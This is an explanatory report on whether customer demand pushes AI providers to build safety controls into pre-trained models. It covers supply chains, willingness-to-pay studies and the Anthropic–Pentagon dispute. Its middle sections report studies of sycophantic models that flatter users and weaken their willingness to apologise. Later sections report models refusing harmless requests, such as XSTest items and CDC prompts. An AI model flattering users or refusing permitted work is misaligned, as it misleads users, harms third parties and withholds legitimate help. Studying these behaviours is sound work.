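# Will the Market Build Safety Controls into Pre-trained AI Models?

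## Built-in controls and the case for leaving them to the market

Most firms that offer an AI product build it on a pre-trained model, one that another firm has already trained. The model comes with limits that its supplier chose, such as topics on which it gives no help, checks on what users type, and conditions on who may open an account. A built-in control is any such restriction that the supplier adds before customers receive the model, whether in the model itself or in the service around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices legal requirements. Much therefore depends on whether customer demand will lead suppliers to build in controls, and on which harms remain if it does.

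### How a model reaches its users

In the early years of machine learning, one organisation usually did everything from collecting data to testing the finished model. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) traces how that changed. Free datasets such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, meant researchers didn't have to gather their own. Transfer learning, a family of methods for adapting an existing model to a new task, removed much of the training. After 2022, general models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini made it normal to build on someone else's work. Cost explains much of this shift. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by Bengio and colleagues' account, and training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

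*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency that wants a chatbot to deal with its customers. The upstream provider trains a model on vast amounts of text over weeks or months, then trains it further to answer questions usefully. The agency is the downstream firm, which builds a product on a model that another firm supplies. It writes instructions telling the model to act as a booking assistant, connects it to the reservation records, perhaps trains it a little further on old customer emails, and puts the result on its website. When a traveller asks whether she can cancel her flight, the website sends the question to the provider's computers, where the model produces an answer that appears under the agency's name.

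If the answer contains bad legal advice about cancellation terms, the traveller blames the agency. In Tsoy's framework, the downstream firm bears the whole cost of such an accident because a provider does not fully control how other firms deploy its model. The agency can train a safer version on its own private data, which helps nobody else, or pay the provider for more safety training, which improves the model for every agency that uses it, including competitors.

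Real chains are often longer. Hopkins and colleagues describe a medical app that summarises doctors' visits, for which one organisation trains the language model, another adapts it, and two hospitals supply the data. Early links in such a chain constrain later ones. When the researchers imposed certain fairness criteria on an upstream model, the trade-off between fairness and performance changed in downstream models. They point out that a downstream firm may be unable to undo a supplier's choice without changing supplier.

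### What a provider can build in

Providers can first build in safety controls when they choose the training data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, screens out material such as scientific papers on potentially dangerous viruses, according to Kahn's (2025) Fortune article, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. A model trained without those papers is less able to help someone misuse them. Bengio and colleagues judge that filtering works better against a broad field of knowledge than against a narrow behaviour. Filtering is also hard to do well because the datasets are enormous, filters make errors, and the same page of virology can help a vaccine researcher or somebody planning an attack.

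Providers train a model to refuse requests once it can already hold a conversation. People rate its answers, and training adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to favour answers the raters approve of. Providers also collect prompts that have tricked the model into harmful answers and train it to decline them. Such training could lead the agency's chatbot to refer legal questions to a lawyer. But refusals are less dependable in languages that are rare in the training data, and attackers keep finding prompts that get round them.

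Classifiers are separate programs, usually AI models themselves, that check a user's message before it reaches the main model or an answer before it reaches the user. They can block or divert either one. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs) to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests.

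Account rules determine who may use a model and for what. A provider can watch for suspicious use and close the accounts behind it. Kahn credits Anthropic's team for this work with uncovering Chinese hackers who were using Claude to penetrate infrastructure networks in Vietnam. Account rules can also relax the other controls for people the provider trusts. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas, and Anthropic offered it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September its successor, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to vetted partners.

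Two products built on the same model can thus have quite different restrictions, because some restrictions sit outside the model. This matters when the provider gives the model away. With a hosted model, customers send requests over a network and the provider keeps the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, but the download includes only the controls inside those parameters.

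| Built-in control | Where it sits | Does it travel with an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | In what the model has learned | Yes |
| Training to refuse | In the model's parameters | Yes, though users can retrain the model to weaken it |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | In software that the provider runs around the model | No, but whoever runs the model can add their own |
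| Account rules | In the provider's terms, monitoring and power to cut off access | No; a licence may forbid some uses, but the provider has no account to close |

A travel agency that downloads an open-weight model can still put a filter in front of it, but the agency must choose and pay for that filter itself. Any controls built into a hosted model apply even if the agency never thought of them. Hosting also lets a provider correct a fault for all customers at once, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have already copied. However, some providers let customers train a hosted model further, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that firms that modify a supplied model can compromise its safety features, sometimes unintentionally.

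### The case for the market

The argument for leaving built-in controls to the market starts from the claim that customers want safe components. A chatbot that insults travellers or invents refund rights could damage a travel agency's reputation and would bring it no benefit. Larger firms have more to lose. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the business-software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure than competing models.

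Their demand then has to reach the provider. For this the agency doesn't need expertise in machine learning, only the ability to take its money elsewhere, as firms already do. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, used only OpenAI's models in its office assistant until it found that Anthropic's Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Microsoft switched because of performance, but customers can switch because of safety too. The sums are large enough for providers to notice. According to figures the two companies gave investors in the summer of 2025, revenue from business access to their models was $3.1 billion for Anthropic and $2.9 billion for OpenAI.

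Scale also spreads safety controls. A few providers serve a great many customers, so whatever they build in for the demanding ones reaches the rest. A survey by Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at about 20%. (Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the figures.) A provider pays once to train a model to refuse a request, and supplying that model to another thousand customers adds nothing to the training cost. A small agency that would never have commissioned safety training gets it because a bank wanted it. The controls become a de facto standard, a practice that is common because leading suppliers follow it, without any rule requiring it.

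The last step in the argument is that these controls cover the harms that matter, because the outputs that embarrass a company overlap with those that injure the public. Kahn writes that business customers believe Claude is harder to push into giving instructions for a bioweapon, revealing company secrets or producing hate speech. Of these, bioweapon instructions and hate speech concern the public as well as the customer. On this view, providers don't need to be public-spirited, because their customers fear bad publicity from the same outputs that worry everyone else. Supporters can add that markets move faster than legislatures. The best models improve from month to month, as Bengio and colleagues observe, while major legislation typically takes years.

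The case for leaving safety controls to the market is serious, and parts of it describe things that have already happened. But each step in the argument depends on the one before. Customers may want safety but be unable to recognise it. Providers may find the demand unprofitable to meet, or they may meet it fully and still fail to protect people who were never customers. The following sections test each step.

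### How a market can fail

Economists call it a market failure when trade between self-interested parties leaves society worse off than it could have been, even if nobody behaved badly. Three kinds of market failure are relevant to built-in controls.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. The traveller who got the wrong cancellation advice is the agency's customer and will complain to it, but someone whose photograph a stranger turns into a fake sexual image has no contract with anyone in the chain. Bengio and colleagues use the fake image case to show how a product can cost society more than it costs to develop. Customer demand doesn't reflect the harm to such victims unless their treatment becomes a scandal.

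Information asymmetry means that the seller knows more about a product's quality than the buyer can find out. Providers know what is in the training data, which safety problems arose during development and how the model did in internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, some of it for legitimate commercial and security reasons. An agency comparing two models mostly sees prices, published test scores and a sales presentation.

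Free riding means benefiting from another firm's spending without contributing to it. Suppose extra safety training would cost the provider $100,000 and save each of five competing agencies $30,000 in refunds and complaints. The training is worth doing, because together the agencies would save $150,000. But no single agency will pay $100,000 to save $30,000, and each would rather the others paid, since they all get the improved model. The provider can try to recover the money by charging every agency more, but it may not recover enough. Using a formal model of this kind of market, Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little because it is not fully paid for the benefit its safety work creates.

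### Ethics as another firm's job

An older worry about supply chains concerns working habits more than prices. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. They studied modularity, the practice of dividing a large program into self-contained parts so that a programmer can use one part without knowing what goes on inside the others. Modularity is standard good practice in engineering, but Widder and Nafus found that it also shaped whom engineers held responsible for harm. Interviewees readily agreed that AI could do damage, but almost always considered preventing it the job of someone else in the chain.

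How engineers distanced themselves from responsibility depended on where they worked in the chain. One who worked far upstream compared himself to a maker of pipe machinery whose customer turns the pipes into gun barrels. An engineer in the middle, who assembled translation demonstrations from existing parts, did not take full responsibility for the framework he had used. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and put the final responsibility on the client who deployed the service. Further down, a technical lead who built virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users, and said he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

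If these attitudes are common, the first two steps of the market case are in doubt. The travel agency assumes that the provider has handled safety, the provider assumes that the agency will test its own chatbot, and neither asks the other. Scale may make this worse, because a provider whose controls reach more clients is also further from the people its model affects. A researcher on an open-source framework told Widder and Nafus that he knew his current clients but could not keep track of what 10,000 would do.

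The same interviews contain evidence for the other side. Some participants thought that a reputation for responsible AI won sales, and one said his company had cancelled a contract after a customer's use of its software drew bad publicity. But another feared that raising ethics with every client would drive business away. Twenty-seven interviews, some of them with existing contacts, cannot show which experience is typical. They also predate ChatGPT. A provider that hosts its model today can monitor how customers use it, which the developer of a freely downloadable library could not do.

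The mismatch between the habit and the technology remains. Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI components blend like the ingredients of a soup instead of behaving like modules, so after a downstream firm has adapted a model, it is hard to say which behaviour came from whom. An agency and its provider could each believe in good faith that the bad cancellation advice was the other's fault.

Yet the habit of treating safety as someone else's job could also favour built-in controls. A firm with this habit has a reason to buy a model that already includes them, and to pay extra to avoid thinking about them. This helps only if safety affects which model the firm chooses.

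## What customers pay for when they choose a model

A travel agency that wants a safe model will probably ask whether it keeps customer records private, resists hackers and gets the refund rules right. These qualities protect the agency and the people it serves. A model can have all three and still help a swindler write to a pensioner who has never heard of the agency. The case that the market will build in safety controls depends on buyers also paying for the pensioner's protection, or at least for things that happen to protect her.

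Researchers can describe hypothetical products and ask people which they would choose. This lets them vary one feature at a time, but respondents lose nothing by exaggerating how much they value a feature. Researchers can also have people bid money they have earned in an experiment. Exaggerating can then cost them money, though the sums are small and the setting is artificial. Or researchers can look at what customers have bought. Purchases involve real budgets, but a model comes as a bundle of features, and purchase records don't show which ones the customer wanted.

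### What people say they would pay

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each user made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, and could refuse both. The plans differed in monthly price, whether human reviewers would read conversations, whether the provider would train models on them, and whether answers would contain sponsored content.

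Zou varied price independently of the other features, so people's choices show how much they would pay for each one. Adding $1 to a plan's price lowered the chance that people chose it by about one percentage point. Ruling out human review raised the chance by 11.6 points, so a plan without human review could cost an estimated $11.20 more a month and stay just as attractive. People would pay $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and only $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. They would pay $9.45 to avoid human review for tasks that were not sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones.

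These are large sums for a monthly subscription, and people's behaviour doesn't match them. More than 80% of respondents said they were concerned about how providers use their data, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Zou, who works at Profound, attributes the gap more to a lack of knowledge than to indifference, and treats the dollar figures as relative values, not as what people would actually pay. Usage didn't match trust either. Of the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher, yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for 7%.

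Every feature in Zou's experiment protects the person who pays. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of features in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to each imagine one of three situations: an AI system helping with a diagnosis, assessing a bank loan or teaching a course. Each participant then chose between two systems 11 times. Each system was labelled with four ethical principles drawn at random from a list of 11, including privacy, fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and solidarity.

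Privacy came first, followed by fairness and transparency. Solidarity came last, though sustainability was statistically indistinguishable from it. But the differences were small. If two systems differ only in that one promises privacy and the other solidarity, the fitted model implies that 56% of people would choose privacy, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Avoiding harm would be chosen over solidarity by 54%, and beneficence, which covers the common good, by 52%.

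The averages hide differences between participants. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their pattern of choices, and the largest, at 47%, showed no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. They call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members leave such matters to regulators, though the choices alone cannot show why people made them. Another 8% cared intensely about avoiding harm, and by the same calculation about 89% of them would choose a harm-avoiding system over one that offered solidarity. Avoiding harm mattered more in the medical setting and less in the financial one, where fairness ranked first. It also mattered far more in Australia than in China.

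Even the preference for avoiding harm may have little to do with concern for other people. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, the borrower or the student, so a harmless system was one that would not harm them. Carroll and colleagues similarly interpret the demand for fairness in lending as a wish to have one's own application treated without bias. Participants ranked solidarity and sustainability, the principles that most clearly concern other people, lowest. Because the systems had no prices, the experiment does not show whether a provider would recover the cost of adopting any of these principles.

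### Bids with money at stake

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people played a shopping game for coins worth two cents each. A standard basket of products earned them 20 coins. A basket personalised by an AI system earned 35, but to get it they had to hand over personal data, and if the data leaked, a seller's pricing algorithm would later charge them 30 coins more. Some participants knew the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. A comparison group faced the same possible surcharge from a lottery instead of a leak.

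When people knew the odds, about half used the AI system, whether they faced a possible privacy leak or a lottery. When the odds were vague, 56% used it in the lottery version, 42% when a leak would expose their preferences, and 34% when it would expose their age, gender and income. Providers can therefore lose business when customers don't know the privacy risk, which gives them a commercial reason to offer guarantees.

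Participants then bid for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. The computer drew a random price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price. People do best by bidding what the label is worth to them, since otherwise they could overpay or miss a price they would have accepted. If the chance of losing 30 coins is known to be 30%, the label saves an average of 9 coins for someone who would use the AI system anyway. Nobody should bid above 15 coins, the whole difference between the two baskets. Those who had used the AI system bid 17.7 coins on average, about 35 cents, and those who had avoided it bid 13.6.

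Erlei and colleagues see strong demand for certainty about privacy. The bids are evidence that people will give up money for protection, but there are two reasons to discount them. Bids averaged about 15 on a scale from 0 to 30, which is also what random bidding would produce. And people bid nearly the same amount whether the surcharge came from a data leak or a lottery, so most of the money went towards avoiding the surcharge. Privacy itself seems to have mattered more after a leak. People who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about three coins, while people who learned that they had lost the lottery did not. The label protected only the person who bought it.

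### Paying to be agreed with

Some controls protect users from things they enjoy. For example, models tend to flatter users and take their side, which is called sycophancy. A provider can train a model to do this less, but it is doubtful that customers would reward the provider for it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants read advice about an imaginary quarrel. In the other, they discussed a quarrel of their own with a model set either to endorse their conduct or not to. People rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. The sycophantic answers also reduced people's willingness to apologise or make amends, by 28% in the imaginary quarrels and 10% in the real ones. The person who goes without an apology is not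 the customer, so cannot respond by switching to another model.

People still choose flattery when they can compare it directly with the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the one that agreed. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who picked the one that challenged them valued objective advice. In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

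Some evidence on price comes from hypothetical purchases. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) further trained two versions of a small open-weight model on people's ratings of earlier AI answers. They then had 530 people from 52 countries talk to these versions and the original without knowing which was which. People offered $0.43 and $0.33 more for a weekly subscription to the retrained versions than for the original. The retrained versions were more sycophantic, but they also gave longer and more specific answers. Specificity predicted people's ratings about twice as strongly as sycophancy did, so flattery can explain only part of the higher offers.

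Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions, such as dividing an investment or forecasting a company's earnings, and talked to a chatbot before most of these decisions. In the ordinary version, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised favoured what the user was already inclined to do. In a more sycophantic version, 77% did. Users found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a later conversation. The last difference is barely distinguishable from chance, but it gives no sign that users wanted more sycophancy.

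The findings are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with one that was neutral or critical. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already sycophantic model with a more sycophantic one. The settings also differed, and flattery is more welcome in a quarrel than in a task where a wrong answer costs money. People seem to want roughly as much agreement as they now get. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found that all of them leaned towards the user, with no upward trend since 2024.

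So the market does not appear to be driving providers towards more flattery, but it also gives them little reason to reduce the flattery that exists. How much this matters depends on how the chatbot is used. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot made Conlon and Schwardmann's participants more accurate despite its bias, but in personal quarrels some of the harm fell on somebody outside the conversation.

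### What business customers buy

Firms spend more than private users and have legal risks to consider, so they might choose differently. Surveys of what firms look for tend to come from consultancies, vendors and investors with an interest in the answers, and a manager who ticks "security" on a questionnaire may still buy a cheaper, less secure model. Purchase records are better evidence, although on a narrower question.

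Many of these records come from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many suppliers. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue tracked daily use of the site from May to September 2025. MIT Sloan reported that closed models, whose providers don't release the parameters, accounted for nearly 80% of the text processed and about 96% of the revenue. Customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens (word fragments) for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of world spending on running models, and Nagle thinks it attracts people who are unusually willing to use open models. The preference for closed models may therefore be stronger elsewhere.

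Differences in ability explain less than one might expect about why customers pay eight times as much for a closed model. Nagle and Yue found that open models routinely reach 90% or more of the performance of closed ones, according to ITPro. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared models of the same measured ability and still found open ones 90% cheaper. Customers could be paying the premium for safety training and classifiers, but they could equally be paying for reliability, technical support, a familiar name, or the last few percent of performance on difficult work.

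Estimates of how customers respond to price differ widely and don't settle what customers pay for. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, and took this as a sign that firms pay for quality and reliability where the stakes are high. Demirer and colleagues, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, estimated that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. The *State of AI* figure is a trend across different models, and since more expensive models are often better, it probably hides much of the effect of price. If Demirer and colleagues are right, a provider that raised prices to fund more safety work would lose a noticeable amount of business unless customers valued the result.

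When firms explain why they chose a model, they mostly cite risks to themselves. Salesforce's customers, for example, favoured Anthropic's model because they thought it was more secure. A bank that leaks account details has to answer to its regulator and its depositors, so it will pay to prevent a leak.

### Control over data

Business customers' concern for their own secrets became a public dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. In June, Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models for 30 days. In the Fortune article *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), an adviser to businesses said that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction". Executives feared that providers would learn from their trade secrets or build competing products, although OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they do not train on business customers' data. In August,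 OpenAI reminded customers that it offered to retain none of their data, and previewed a feature called Private Safety Processing that lets customers store the data themselves.

Customers' demand for privacy, which is a kind of safety, reached providers quickly, and one of them competed to meet it. But privacy for the customer can make other people less safe. A provider that keeps no record of conversations has less evidence when it looks for fraud, or for hackers like those Anthropic found attacking Vietnamese networks. Zou found that users would pay most to remove human review, which is also one way a provider can check whether a suspicious conversation is dangerous. The name of OpenAI's new feature suggests an attempt to combine privacy with safety checks. If it works, the trade-off will be milder than it looks.

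Some companies want to go further and run open-weight models on equipment they control, which vendors have begun to call "sovereign AI". Rob Gregory, chief information security officer of the cybersecurity firm Optiv, told Forlini that such companies are "trading control for responsibility". Nobody outside the company sees its data, but the company gives up the provider's classifiers and account rules and has to supply its own.

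It is unclear how many firms have made the trade. Forlini's evidence comes from conversations with advisers and suppliers, some of whom sell related services. Running a model in-house also takes expertise that a small travel agency lacks. Nagle and Yue's figures predate the quarrel, so they cannot show whether it led customers to switch. But firms that do switch to protect themselves remove controls that might have protected others.

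### Whether anyone pays to protect strangers

In the market, customers pay for controls that protect strangers because they fear bad publicity, and this fear protects strangers only from harms that would embarrass the customer. A travel agency isn't embarrassed when a swindler opens his own account and uses the same model to write to a pensioner.

One could test whether customers would pay to protect people like the pensioner by offering them two assistants that worked equally well for them, one of which refused to help defraud others, and varying the price. None of the experiments described here does this, and there may be no published study that does. The test would need real money, because people can easily claim to be generous towards strangers in a questionnaire. For now, the nearest evidence is indirect. Solidarity ranked low in the four countries Carroll and colleagues studied, and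 Cheng and colleagues' participants were ready to return to a model that made them worse at apologising.

In early 2026, however, Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store as OpenAI accepted a defence deal. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes this as a sign that principles can sell. Visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 722 million in March, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). Some visitors may have come because they approved of the refusal and others because the dispute had put Claude in the news, but a count of visits cannot separate the two groups.

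## Customers who want fewer restrictions

The US military was also a customer, and it wanted a model with fewer limits, but Anthropic turned it down in early 2026. Many ordinary customers want fewer limits too, often for good reasons. A control that keeps a poisoner from getting an answer can also block a nurse, and a nurse who is blocked repeatedly may switch to a provider whose model answers her.

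### Refusals that protect nobody

Security researchers often have to show that an attacker could exploit a flaw before anyone will pay to fix it, and attackers would want the code that they write to show this. A doctor treating an overdose asks how much of a drug is fatal, and a crime novelist wants a poisoning that readers will believe. The provider sees only the words of these requests, and someone with worse intentions could type the same words.

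Bengio and colleagues report that several providers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But caution also leads models to refuse harmless requests. *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, contains 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright.

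That model is long out of date, but legitimate customers still run into refusals. In 2025, Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners so that the CDC could use the model in a way that suited its mission, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

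Even an accurate control blocks mostly harmless requests when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, 100 of them dangerous, and its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones while wrongly blocking 1% of the harmless ones. It stops 95 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. If the provider loosens the classifier until it wrongly blocks only 0.1%, it might catch 70 dangerous requests instead of 95. Customers then get about 9,000 fewer refusals, and they don't notice the 25 extra dangerous answers unless one leads to a scandal.

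Complaints from legitimate customers can therefore push a provider either to build a more accurate classifier, which takes research, or to settle for a more lenient one, which takes almost no work.

### The Pentagon's demand

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, already had a less restricted version of Claude. From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. According to the California court, the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two bans were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see what the department typed, and the monitoring software on Claude Gov could not block requests or report to Anthropic.

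In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no military contractor could do business with the company.

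A supply-chain risk designation lets the department exclude a supplier from its sensitive systems. Congress created one such power after 2010 out of concern about attacks on military networks, and the department's 2012 instructions referred to sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would cause, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws. He accepted that the department, not a company, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

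Hegseth objected to a supplier holding a veto over the military. He told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael added the practical concern that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Michael cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports in the court record that connect this episode with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had assured the department that the company had no objection.

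Hegseth's objection to a private veto has merit, because voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not a company that forbids a lawful use. But allowing any lawful use is a weak limit where the law is older than the technology, which was Anthropic's complaint about surveillance. Neither argument explains why the department needed a designation, since a buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere.

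### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued, and two courts reached opposite results under two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the designation before her was unlawful and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael's email to Amodei about a new contract counted against the department. He wrote "I think we are very close here" on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Anthropic also showed, without contradiction, that it cannot access or change a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department tests every new version before using it.

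On 25 September the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny explains that the majority read this law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny the user a function, even with good motives. Anthropic could not access a deployed model, but it trains every new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law required intentional subversion and deception, and she warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation.

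ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions, together with the contract dispute, could make it unreliable for military operations. This reasoning could extend beyond contract terms to any provider that openly trains its model to decline certain military tasks.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The California ruling against the other designation also remains in effect. Government lawyers in that case said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department (Wiley Connect, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*).

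On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse noted that the D.C. Circuit had, in three major cases since 2018, reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

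### What other providers accepted

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a Pentagon deal on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI believed its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best".

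Altman wrote that the Pentagon already "reflects" OpenAI's principles on surveillance and the use of force "in law and policy". If the contract goes no further than existing law and policy, the Pentagon gave up very little. OpenAI could then describe the terms as a red line, while the Pentagon described the same terms as permission for all lawful uses.

By 1 May, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). DW reported that the department spoke of "lawful operational use". *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) gives the permission as "any lawful use" and notes that Amazon and Microsoft were supplying infrastructure. Although some of the companies were still finalising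 details, the Pentagon had taken nine weeks to find several willing suppliers to replace a reluctant one.

A large buyer can thus avoid one provider's restriction if capable rivals will sell without it. But Anthropic kept some bargaining power because its Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and officials still wanted it even though they had other suppliers for everyday work. Breaking Defense noted that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos despite the ban, and Amodei met senior White House officials in April to discuss working together on it.

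### Whether businesses rewarded the refusal

Anthropic feared that the designation would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue overall. It told the California court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries and doubts, and that one partner had switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had reason to stress such losses because it was asking the court for protection. Judge Lin's temporary order of 26 March suspended the government's measures before they could take full effect.

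Spending data from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bill payment for more than 70,000 US firms, suggests that Anthropic's wider business kept growing. In May 2026, 41% of firms in the data subscribed to Anthropic, up 2.5 percentage points in a month, while 39.5% subscribed to OpenAI. Anthropic led for the first time, according to 董 (Dong) in *政府“禁令”反成“背书”*, a Chinese-language article based on TechCrunch reporting. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, said that Anthropic's best month for business adoption was the month the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. He presumably meant the month of fastest growth, since Anthropic's share kept rising afterwards.

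Businesses may have wanted to reward Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon, or they may simply have liked the product; the data would look much the same either way. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a strong reputation among companies, and technology firms make up a large part of Ramp's sample. Anthropic also released a new version of its Opus model in late May, and firms spent mostly on Opus where Ramp could tell which models they were paying for.

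Kharazian's own explanation, given in June after the government had restricted two newer Anthropic models, is that a model gains a halo when officials single it out as too dangerous to use. This appeal has little to do with ethics. A firm that buys Claude for this reason wants a powerful model and may have no interest in its restrictions.

These firms could also approve of Anthropic's refusal without giving up anything they would have used. An accountancy firm, for example, doesn't want to run autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's two bans don't affect its work. Its purchase is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept a control that slowed that work.

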